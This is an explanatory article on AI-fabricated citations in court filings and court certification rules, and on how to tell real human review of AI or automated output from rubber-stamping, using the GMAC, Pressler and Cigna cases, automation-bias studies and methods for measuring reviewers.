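A language model can make up a case name, court and page number that look real. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, the lawyers used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side challenged them, they filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

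Legal AI products can also invent things. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found error rates of 17% to 33% in research tools that look up real documents before answering. Newer versions may do better. Fake citations also spread when lawyers copy from other briefs. The lawyer in *Cassata* said she had copied her text from another lawyer's brief on Westlaw, a legal database, without checking it. A judge had already condemned the non-existent cases in that brief.

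Many of the errors in AI-assisted filings now involve real cases. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, listed 21 errors in a reply brief that cited real cases. Sixteen were fabricated quotations, and the other five misrepresented the law or the facts.

### The time it takes to check forty citations

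The signer must check that each cited case exists, that it supports the point, and that it is still good law, meaning no later decision has overturned it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) gives a method for each check. Lawyers can confirm that a case exists with a free lookup tool, and that it supports the point by reading it carefully. To confirm that it is still good law, they use a citator, a database that tracks how later courts have treated each case.

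Suppose a brief has 40 citations and these checks take one, ten and two minutes:

| Check | Minutes per citation | Time for 40 citations |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | 1 | 40 min |
| It supports the point and contains any quotation | 10 | 6 h 40 min |
| It is still good law | 2 | 1 h 20 min |
| All three | 13 | 8 h 40 min |

A lawyer with five hours a day for review could fully check fewer than three such briefs a week. If she only confirmed that the cases existed, she could check seven a day. Software can do the first check in seconds, but even if it did the third as well, she would still have nearly seven hours of reading per brief. A lawyer who does her own research has read most of the cases by the time she signs, but one who leaves the research to AI still has to read them to sign honestly.

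The quickest check, looking up the cited cases, would have caught none of the 21 errors in the *Fletcher* brief. A program that compared every quotation with its source could have caught the 16 fabricated ones. Somebody had to read the cases and the court record to find the rest. For example, the brief said a decision had reversed a sanction when it had upheld it.

### Standing orders since 2023

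Many American judges issue standing orders, which set extra rules for everyone who appears before them. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal district court in Dallas issued what seems to be the first one on generative AI, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*. It required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted no part of a filing or that "a human being" had checked any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Starr explained that AI systems make up quotations and citations, may be biased, and have sworn no oath to uphold the law.

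A lawyer who signs the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements* promises that AI-drafted language in any filing in the case "will be checked". The lawyer can sign it before anyone has written a brief, so the certificate is not evidence that anyone checked a particular brief.

Courts have since tried several approaches:

- Disclosure: a 2023 order of the bankruptcy court for western Oklahoma requires lawyers to name the AI program and identify the portions it drafted, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Emerging Bankruptcy Issues* (2024).
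- Disclosure with certification: under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Standing Order Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers Judge Ernest Gonzalez's cases, filers name the program and certify that they have "independently verified" the legal and factual assertions. They also certify that using it exposed no confidential information.
- A duty to verify, without disclosure: since June 2026, New York's state courts have let lawyers use AI without saying so, but require them to check that nothing in a filing is fabricated, as LexBlog (2026) reported.
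- A reminder of existing duties, which adds no new step.

The Fifth Circuit proposed a rule that would have made filers certify that any AI-generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human" (quoted in King & Spalding, 2024). Many of the 13 comments the court received argued that existing rules already required accuracy, and Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit AI Rule Criticized as Unnecessary, Ambiguous* (2024) reported fears that the rule would discourage useful applications of AI. The court dropped the rule in June 2024 and instead reminded filers, in its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offence.

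Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called this a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. Bloomberg Law reported that even Starr had told a panel that April he would be willing to roll back his own order once lawyers generally understood AI's flaws. But trial judges within the Fifth Circuit have kept adding certificate requirements. Gonzalez's June 2026 order quotes *Fletcher* and extends his requirement from criminal cases to all cases.

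### More than 2,300 known cases

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started his database in April 2025. It counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations. It also includes a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Earlier totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the database itself, and Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data:

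| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| May 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

Not everyone in these entries was punished. By Vaquill AI's count in October, 885 of the American entries involved people who represented themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

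New cases may be slowing. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The decline may shrink as he finds more decisions. The quarterly figures for 2026, including 117 so far for the fourth quarter, add up to 1,390. That leaves 944 from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025. He seems to have found more than 200 older cases during 2026, and will probably find more from recent quarters.

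### Who pays for someone else's draft

Only one lawyer signed the *Fletcher* brief, and the court ordered her to pay $2,500. When the court asked how she had verified the brief, she described no steps, so it concluded that she had taken none. It also found that she had been evasive about using AI.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a supervisor relies on a colleague's work. In *Cassata*, the supervising lawyer told the court that he had seen no sign of a problem at his level of review, and that any use of AI would have violated the firm's handbook. Kevins replied, quoting a federal case, that the attorney of record is accountable for a filing's accuracy "regardless of degree of involvement". The supervisor's explanation may well have been true, since a fake citation looks normal to anyone who doesn't look up the case.

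Courts have been less uniform about penalties. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but sanctioned only two of them, for $3,000. The third, who was local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. An Illinois court ordered a firm to pay $49,500 and its lawyer to pay $10,000 toward the other side's legal fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

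In April 2026, AI-generated errors came to light in an emergency motion that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's leading law firms, had filed in a New York bankruptcy case. The motion contained invented and misquoted authorities. The firm told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" when using AI, and required them to check every citation independently. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, reports that nobody followed the AI policy and that the firm's ordinary citation check also missed the errors. Opposing lawyers found them. Nine days after the filing, Andrew Dietderich, a senior partner, wrote to the judge, took personal responsibility and attached dozens of corrections.

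A firm with a strict policy, compulsory training and a second check still filed invented cases. The filing was an emergency motion, where one would expect such errors because the lawyers had the least time to read.

Fines alone give lawyers little reason to check citations. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the American entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. Checking all 40 citations in the example would cost $2,600 at $300 an hour. If one unchecked brief in 20 led to a $3,000 penalty, the average penalty per unchecked brief would be $150. The threat to a lawyer's reputation and licence matters more. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

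### What a certificate adds

A certificate might warn people who have never heard of invented citations, which may help those without lawyers most. The warning is less useful to lawyers now than it was in 2023, as Starr anticipated.

Supporters also argue that a certificate makes misconduct easier to prove. In *Fletcher*, the court had to send the lawyer two rounds of questions before she admitted using AI. If she had signed a certificate, the court could have compared it with the brief. But courts can punish a false citation without proving where it came from. Kevins spent several paragraphs on whether the lawyer had used AI, then held that citing non-existent cases was sanctionable either way.

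A certificate does not give a lawyer more time to read. One who signs a brief without opening the cited cases can sign a certificate just as quickly, which supports the critics who say that certificates duplicate Rule 11. Disclosure rules may also require a careful lawyer who used AI to tidy her sentences to file the same notice as one who let it write the whole brief. Some lawyers will avoid useful tools so as not to attract suspicion.

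There is little evidence on whether certificates reduce errors. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem has persisted despite standing orders and training. One lawyer kept filing false citations after a New York federal judge had criticized him, and the judge concluded that he "was not dissuaded by court orders", according to the National Law Review. These examples show that orders don't stop everyone, but not whether they reduce errors overall.

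The rising number of cases can't settle the question either, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 100 contain invented material. The next year they file 100,000 and 400 do. The count has quadrupled, but the error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.4%. The recent decline in cases is just as hard to interpret, since judges may have grown tired of writing a decision about each fake case.

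Measuring the rate would require checking filings that nobody has complained about. Yin (2026) did this for science in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, which audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 alone were hallucinated. Someone could do the same with a random sample of briefs. Many federal courthouses assign cases to judges at random, so comparing briefs filed before judges in the same courthouse who do and don't require certificates would be a fair test of whether certificates work.

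Until someone runs that test, a plain duty to verify, as in New York, seems the better rule because it warns people without penalising disclosure. If a court wants a certificate, it should ask the signer to confirm, for each brief, that someone has opened every cited case and found the quoted words in it. A specific statement like this is harder to sign without thinking than a general promise.

### Checking at the courthouse

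Judges can't take over the checking. If a judge received ten briefs a week with 40 citations each, a full check would take about 87 hours, more than a full working week for two law clerks. Clerks do read the cases that matter most to a ruling, but they could easily miss a fake case cited for a minor point. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sits on a very busy court in Laredo, Texas, wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI's false citations, Bloomberg Law reported in December 2025. Two federal judges have published rulings that contained AI errors.

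Courts therefore depend on the opposing side to catch errors, as Sullivan & Cromwell's case shows. This fails when the opposing side lacks the time or training to check, or doesn't respond, as often happens in mass-produced debt-collection suits.

Automatic checks at filing would help with the simplest errors. The Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation Hicks writes for, offers software that checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in its records and flags any it can't find. A court could run something similar on every brief as it arrives, using almost no staff time.

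Rejecting flagged briefs automatically would be a mistake, because no collection of cases is complete. If the database lacked 1% of genuine citations, a brief with 40 genuine ones would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The system could instead show the flags to the filer, who would correct each flagged citation or attach a copy of the case. A copy isn't proof that the case exists, since the lawyers in *Mata* supplied fake ones, but a clerk would have only a few copies to examine.

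The same system could search each cited case for the words a brief quotes, which might have caught most of the errors in *Fletcher* before a judge saw them. It would not show whether a real, accurately quoted case supports the argument. Hicks cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. A brief could pass every automatic check and still contain these mistakes, so the lawyer who signs it would still have the nearly seven hours of reading to do.

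## Telling real review from nominal approval

A judge can't tell from a signed brief whether the lawyer spent seven hours reading the cited cases or didn't read them at all. In three American cases, computer records or sworn testimony later revealed how quickly people had been signing documents. Staff or software prepared the documents in bulk, much as AI does now, and a named person approved them, though none of the cases involved generative AI.

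| Organisation | What the signer approved | Volume | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMAC Mortgage | Foreclosure affidavits and other documents | 6,000 to 10,000 a month for one signer | About a minute at most, at the higher volume |
| Pressler and Pressler | Lawsuits against debtors | Usually 300 to 400 a day for one lawyer | Four seconds for the lawsuit in dispute |
| Cigna | Refusals to pay medical claims | Over 300,000 in two months, across its doctors | 1.2 seconds on average |

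### Foreclosure affidavits at GMAC

A US mortgage company can ask a court to decide a foreclosure case without a trial, supporting the request with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the facts. Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), taken in Florida that December, he estimated that his team brought him about 10,000 documents a month, including deeds and mortgage assignments. In the *Oral Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), taken six months later in a Maine case, he put the number at 6,000 to 8,000.

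Stephan testified in Maine that he quickly compared the main figures with GMAC's computer system. He did not check whether the exhibits were attached, although he swore in the affidavit that they were. A notary then certified that he had appeared in person, which he had not. He relied on outside lawyers to get the information right, and lawyers then submitted his affidavit to the court as proof of that information.

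Affidavits like these were easy to produce and could win a case without a witness in court. Levy (2011), dissenting in *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* in Maine's highest court, observed that little stops a careless signer from producing an affidavit that looks trustworthy. A Florida court had already sanctioned GMAC in 2006 for the same practices.

They came to wider attention because Nicolle Bradbury, a Maine homeowner, fought her foreclosure and her lawyer questioned Stephan under oath. The trial court found that the affidavit had been submitted in bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae, which had brought the case, to pay $23,779.36 of her legal costs. A majority of the high court upheld the penalty. Levy wanted the trial court to hold a hearing on whether to punish anyone for contempt.

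Testimony from employees of J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo raised similar concerns, according to the Congressional Research Service's report on "robo-signing". The attorneys general of all 50 states opened a joint investigation (ProPublica, *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*). In 2012 five mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, Ally, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with an independent monitor and penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Justice Department, *$25 Billion Mortgage Servicing Agreement Filed in Federal Court*).

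The *Settlement Term Sheet* (2012) required signers to have personal knowledge of what they swore to. It also required the companies to employ enough people and give them reasonable time, and it banned volume-based pay that encouraged undue haste. The staffing, time and pay rules addressed the causes of signing without knowledge, which a stricter oath would not have done.

### Four seconds on a lawsuit

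Ralph Gulko, a lawyer at the New Jersey firm Pressler and Pressler, approved lawsuits against people who owed money. Software and non-lawyers checked each creditor's data for problems such as a bankruptcy, then filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. Gulko saw the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another, and he signed by typing "GD", for "good".

One of the debtors, Daniel Bock, sued the firm. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), federal judge McNulty found that Gulko had reviewed 673 complaints on the day he approved Bock's, and had rejected ten of them. Computer records showed that Bock's file had been open for four seconds.

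American law forbids debt collectors from misleading people. McNulty held that a complaint signed by a lawyer is misleading unless that lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and made a reasonable inquiry into the claim. He did not object to automation, and the earlier checks may well have removed most of the bad claims. But nobody at the firm had seen Bock's contract with his bank or the agreement that transferred his debt to the firm's client.

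The firm called its method the "secret sauce" that gave it an advantage over competitors. When it appealed, two federal consumer agencies argued that four seconds was too short "under any conceivable standard", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015). In 2016 the appeals court vacated the judgment without deciding whether four seconds was too short, because it wanted McNulty to consider first whether Bock had suffered a concrete enough injury to sue. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017), McNulty found that Bock had, and said he would re-enter the judgment.

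Bock's damages were $1,000, the most the law allowed without proof of actual loss. If the firm's method saved it $3.50 per complaint, it would recover that sum in a day of 300 complaints.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records from the insurer Cigna. A Cigna system called PXDX checked each test or procedure against a list of the illnesses for which Cigna would cover it. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the resulting denials in batches, without opening the patients' files.

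At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a different decision, whether to approve care in advance, and some of its doctors complained that this was too little time, according to a later ProPublica story republished by PNHP. At four minutes each, the same denials would have taken 20,000 hours.

Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had been cheaper to pay many small claims. PXDX removed most of that cost. Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials and save about $2.4 million a year. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test, and an outside reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

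Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm".

A congressional committee chair demanded information from the company, and in March 2025 a federal judge let some of the class action's claims proceed, Courthouse News reported. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026, and trial was scheduled for 30 November 2027, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

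In all three organisations, a manager could have multiplied the number of approvals by a realistic review time and seen that the signers couldn't be doing the work. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. The same calculation would have exposed BF Borgers's audits, and it can expose an engineer who stamps other people's plans.

### What less time does to patent examination

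These cases show hurried approvals, but they don't measure how much better the decisions would have been with more time. The study of US patent examiners that Naito cited comes closer to measuring this. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through promotions that each reduced the hours allowed per application. Comparing each examiner's decisions before and after promotion keeps differences between strict and lenient examiners from distorting the result. The study also adjusted for the examiner's experience, the year and the type of technology.

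Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman's own summary of the work. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reported two of the main estimates, based on 1.4 million applications:

- Examiners at grade GS-14, who get the least time, granted patents at a rate 29% higher than those at GS-7.
- Doubling everyone's time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

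Promotion also brings more pay and authority, so reduced time may not explain the whole difference. The second estimate is less certain, because no examiner's time doubled.

Whether nominal review ends in approval or denial depends on what happens if the reviewer finds nothing. The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner has to grant it unless they find a reason to reject it. At Cigna the computer had already marked the claims for denial, and doctors who didn't open the files denied them. The easiest outcome for an AI draft is usually approval. An organisation could reverse this by having drafts expire if nobody records what they checked, although reviewers might then write the same note on every draft.

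### Why people with enough time still miss errors

Bartolucci and Vivo's model shows that a reviewer with a long queue may have good reason to check less. The software firms in Chen and Stratton's study avoided this by spending more time on review, but extra time doesn't guarantee attention.

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

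Experience therefore helps a lot but does not solve the problem, which makes the loss of experienced reviewers more worrying. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang report that overloaded experts burn out, and warn that organisations may replace them with junior colleagues who are readier to trust AI and sign quickly.

People are also more likely to miss things that appear rarely. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

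Suppose a reviewer of AI drafts behaved the same way. Among 10,000 drafts, an AI that made an error in half of them would leave 350 uncaught errors, and one that made an error in 1% would leave 30. The second AI would make 50 times fewer errors, but the number left uncaught would fall only about twelvefold because the reviewer would be worse at finding them.

People may also put in less effort when they know a machine is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI of differing quality to help them assess job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were less accurate than those with the worse one.

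### The rising price of attention

An employer might pay people to stay vigilant, but Bastani and Cachon argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* that this costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

A simple example shows why. Suppose that checking a draft properly takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer, and that a proper check catches every error. The employer can't see whether she checked, so it pays her a bonus for each draft that turns out to be sound. If the AI makes an error in 10% of drafts, a reviewer who skips the check loses the bonus one time in ten. The bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worth her while. If the AI errs in only 1% of drafts, she can skip 100 checks and expect to lose one bonus, so the bonus has to be $100:

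smallest bonus that motivates checking = cost of effort / chance that a draft contains an error

The employer pays this bonus on almost every draft, but each check is worth less as the AI improves. If an uncaught error costs $5,000, a check is worth $500 on average when 10% of drafts contain an error and $50 when 1% do. At 1%, the employer would have to pay $100 for a check worth $50, and would do better to stop asking for one.

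The problem arises because the employer learns about the reviewer's effort only when the AI makes a mistake. The employer can learn more by secretly adding a known error to 5% of drafts. A reviewer who skips the check then risks her bonus at least one time in 20, however good the AI is, so a bonus of $20 is enough to make checking worthwhile. This calculation leaves out hourly pay and professional pride, which employers can also rely on.

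### When the signer takes the blame

Besides "liability sponge," Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. Taking the blame protects the company and its technology, the way a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash.

The courts in Maine and New Jersey avoided this, at least financially, because their orders were against Fannie Mae and the law firm. But people still associate robo-signing with Stephan, although he had three days' training and worked within a process that GMAC had set up. If GMAC had dismissed him and given his successor 10,000 documents a month, the same thing would have happened again.

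### Legal tests of meaningful involvement

European law tries to distinguish a real human decision from an automated one with a person's name on it. Three sets of rules matter most:

| Rule | What it covers | What the human must be able to do | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects | Change the decision, after considering the relevant data | May 2018 |
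| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Similar decisions | Take a meaningful part in the decision | February 2026 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | Understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it | December 2027 for most listed uses; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the restriction by adding a token human, because the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The restriction may therefore still apply when a person makes the final lending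 decision.

The UK act defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. It allows more automated decisions than before, but people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

Article 14 of the AI Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026. The dates in the table come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Gaube and colleagues describe Article 14's purpose as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The article mainly regulates how companies design their systems. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

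None of these rules sets a minimum time per decision. Still, a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a file would almost certainly fail the GDPR test, because nobody can consider the relevant data that quickly. The programmer's billing changes would usually fall outside all three rules, since approving code is not a decision about a particular person.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

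In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. He argues that requiring oversight can therefore do harm by letting an agency adopt a flawed system, tell the public that a human is in charge, and blame that human when something goes wrong. Green would first make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to allow it.

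One reply is that even poor oversight can prevent many errors, as it may have in Michigan's benefit-fraud cases. Another is that a person whose benefits have stopped needs somebody with the power to restore them. If the law stopped requiring human involvement and nothing replaced that requirement, some agencies would automate fully.

Both replies are fair, but neither answers Green's main point that nobody should count a human reviewer as a safeguard without evidence. Gaube and colleagues similarly propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An agency could meet Green's demand by testing its reviewers, and most of the evidence it needs is easy to collect.

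### Measuring time and rejections

Time per item is the easiest measure to collect, because most systems already record when someone opens a file and when they approve it. The organisation first needs to know how long a real review takes. It can give competent reviewers items with known errors and find the shortest time in which they still catch nearly all the errors.

Suppose this minimum is 12 minutes for a typical billing change. The programmer with a hundred changes a day would need 20 hours to review them all, so most of her approvals must be nominal. Her average of three minutes could mean that she spends three minutes on every change, or that she gives 25 changes the full 12 minutes and approves the other 75 unread. The organisation therefore has to look at the individual times as well as the average.

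A very short time between opening a file and approving it is strong evidence that no substantive review took place, but a long time proves little, since the reviewer may have left the file open without reading it.

Rejection rates are also easy to collect, but they are useful only when compared with how many items were faulty. Gulko rejected 1.5% of the complaints he reviewed that day. That might have been about right if earlier checks had removed nearly all the faulty ones, or much too low otherwise. His rejections also don't show that he read the complaints, because software and staff had already flagged some problems for him.

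If 5% of items contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 80% of them, she will reject 4% of all items. The chance that she approves 100 in a row is then less than 2%. A manager who sees such a run should find out whether the drafts have improved or the reviewer has stopped reading them.

### Planting errors

Planted errors can test a signer as they tested pharmacy technicians. Suppose an organisation hides 20 serious errors among 1,000 drafts and the reviewer catches 12, or 60%. With only 20 errors, that estimate is imprecise: the 95% confidence interval for the reviewer's catch rate runs from about 36% to 81%.

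This reviewer probably catches fewer than 80% of errors, because someone who catches 80% would find 12 or fewer out of 20 only about 3% of the time. But the test can't distinguish a reviewer who catches half the errors from one who catches 70%.

The organisation can also estimate how many real errors escaped. Suppose the reviewer found 30 real errors in the same drafts. If she catches real errors as often as planted ones, the range looks like this:

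| Share of errors she catches | Real errors in the drafts | Real errors that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 37 | 7 |
| 60% | 50 | 20 |
| 36% | 83 | 53 |

With 200 planted errors and 120 caught, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%. Most organisations would have to spread that many errors over several months or several reviewers. If they pool reviewers, the result is a rate for the whole group and may hide one person who catches almost nothing.

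The planted errors have to resemble the ones the AI makes, as in a test of an AI checker. A tax calculation that rounds the wrong way on refunds tests whether the reviewer understood the change better than a misspelled variable name does. Past errors that reached customers are a good source. The organisation also has to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure a missed one never takes effect. For prescriptions or medical images, this means using copies that no patient's care depends on.

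Reviewers who know that errors are being planted may look harder than usual, but if the planting never stops, the extra care becomes part of ordinary work. Continual planting also keeps errors from becoming as rare as the tools in Wolfe and colleagues' images.

### A second reader who doesn't know the answer

In blind second review, another competent person examines a random sample of items without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. If the second reviewer finds ten serious errors and the first had caught eight of them, the first reviewer appears to catch about 80% of serious errors.

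This method avoids the need to invent errors, but it requires a full review of every item in the sample. It also overestimates the share of errors caught if both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds, as two similar AI checkers may. Planted errors can make up for this, since whoever plants them can include those kinds.

### Whether the signer can refuse

A reviewer who finds an error has to be able to stop the work. The organisation can check how many of her last ten refusals stood, who overruled the others, and whether refusing affected her pay or next appraisal. If there are no refusals, it can ask reviewers privately what they think would happen if they refused work. A reviewer who loses a bonus for every late item has less power to refuse than her job description suggests, which is presumably why the mortgage settlement dealt with pay.

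People can game each of these measures once their jobs depend on the results:

| Measure | How people can game it | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Leave files open, or approve in batches after a delay | Compare total review time with the hours worked, and record what the reviewer opened |
| Rejection rate | Reject drafts for trivial faults | Count only serious faults that a second person confirms |
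| Planted errors | Plant easy ones, warn the reviewers, or reject everything | Have an outsider choose the errors, and count sound drafts that reviewers reject |
| Blind second review | Choose a friendly colleague, or reveal the first decision | Assign reviewers at random and hide the decision |
| Power to refuse | Let refusals stand only when nothing important depends on them | Look at refusals that delayed a release or cost money |

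A manager who wants good numbers has as much reason to game the measures as the reviewer does, so someone outside the manager's team should run the tests. It is also better to use the first results to adjust the workload than to punish people, because a reviewer who expects punishment will hide that she has too much to read.

*AI and the Accountability Lag*, the Stanford Law School article cited earlier, suggests asking who would review the extra decisions, and who could stop the system, if its use grew a hundredfold. For the programmer, use has already grown tenfold. She could test whether she has the power to refuse by signing only the ten changes she had time to review today and returning the other ninety. She has that power if the changes wait or her employer finds another qualified person with time to read them. If her manager instead has a colleague approve all ninety within the hour,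 she lacks it, and training her to review more carefully won't help.

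## Judging whether sign-off limits what AI achieves overall

If the programmer returns ninety changes a day and nobody else can review them, her company ships ten, the same as before AI. Economists call a step like hers a weak link because the slowest step in a sequence limits output, however fast the others become.

### A ceiling on the gain

Suppose a team spends 70% of its hours on drafting and 30% on review. AI then speeds up the drafting, while each item needs as much review as before. If people can move freely between the two jobs, the team's output rises by this factor:

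overall speed-up = 1 / (review share + drafting share / drafting speed-up)

| Drafting becomes faster by a factor of | Output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 3.26 |
| No limit | 3.33 |

Even if drafting takes no time, the team can produce at most about 3.3 times as much (1 ÷ 0.3). Faster review soon becomes more valuable than faster drafting. Once AI drafts ten times faster, a further tenfold speedup in drafting adds 21% to output, while halving review time adds 68%.

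The ceiling is lower if AI drafts are harder to check, falling to about 1.7 if they need twice as much review as human ones. It is lower still if the people who used to draft aren't qualified to sign. If only three people in a team of ten may review, and reviewing already took all their time, eliminating drafting time does not increase what the team can approve.

### Where the gains shrink on GitHub

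In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for weak links in the GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that edit files while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and return a pull request.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been about as active but never visibly adopted it. The non-adopter's figures came from exactly one year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may use it privately. This is how much the adopters' activity had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, compared with their matches:

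| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents the developer watches | Agents working alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | About +1,630% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% | About +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | About +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | About +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not reported | About +30% |

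The last column adds up estimates from different groups of developers. Some of the gain may also come from people adopting tools just as they get busier. Developers who adopted Docker, which doesn't use AI, were still making 23% more commits months later.

From these results, Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. At 0.25, if AI-written code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a developer would use about 2.5% more of it per hour of effort. In their model, unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by at most 59%.

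They call the model highly stylized, and they fitted it to the autocomplete results alone. For agents that developers watch, it predicts much smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than the study found, probably because those agents also do some of the later work. The ceiling therefore rose as the tools improved. All the adopters in the study had started by December 2025, and the agents have become much more capable since.

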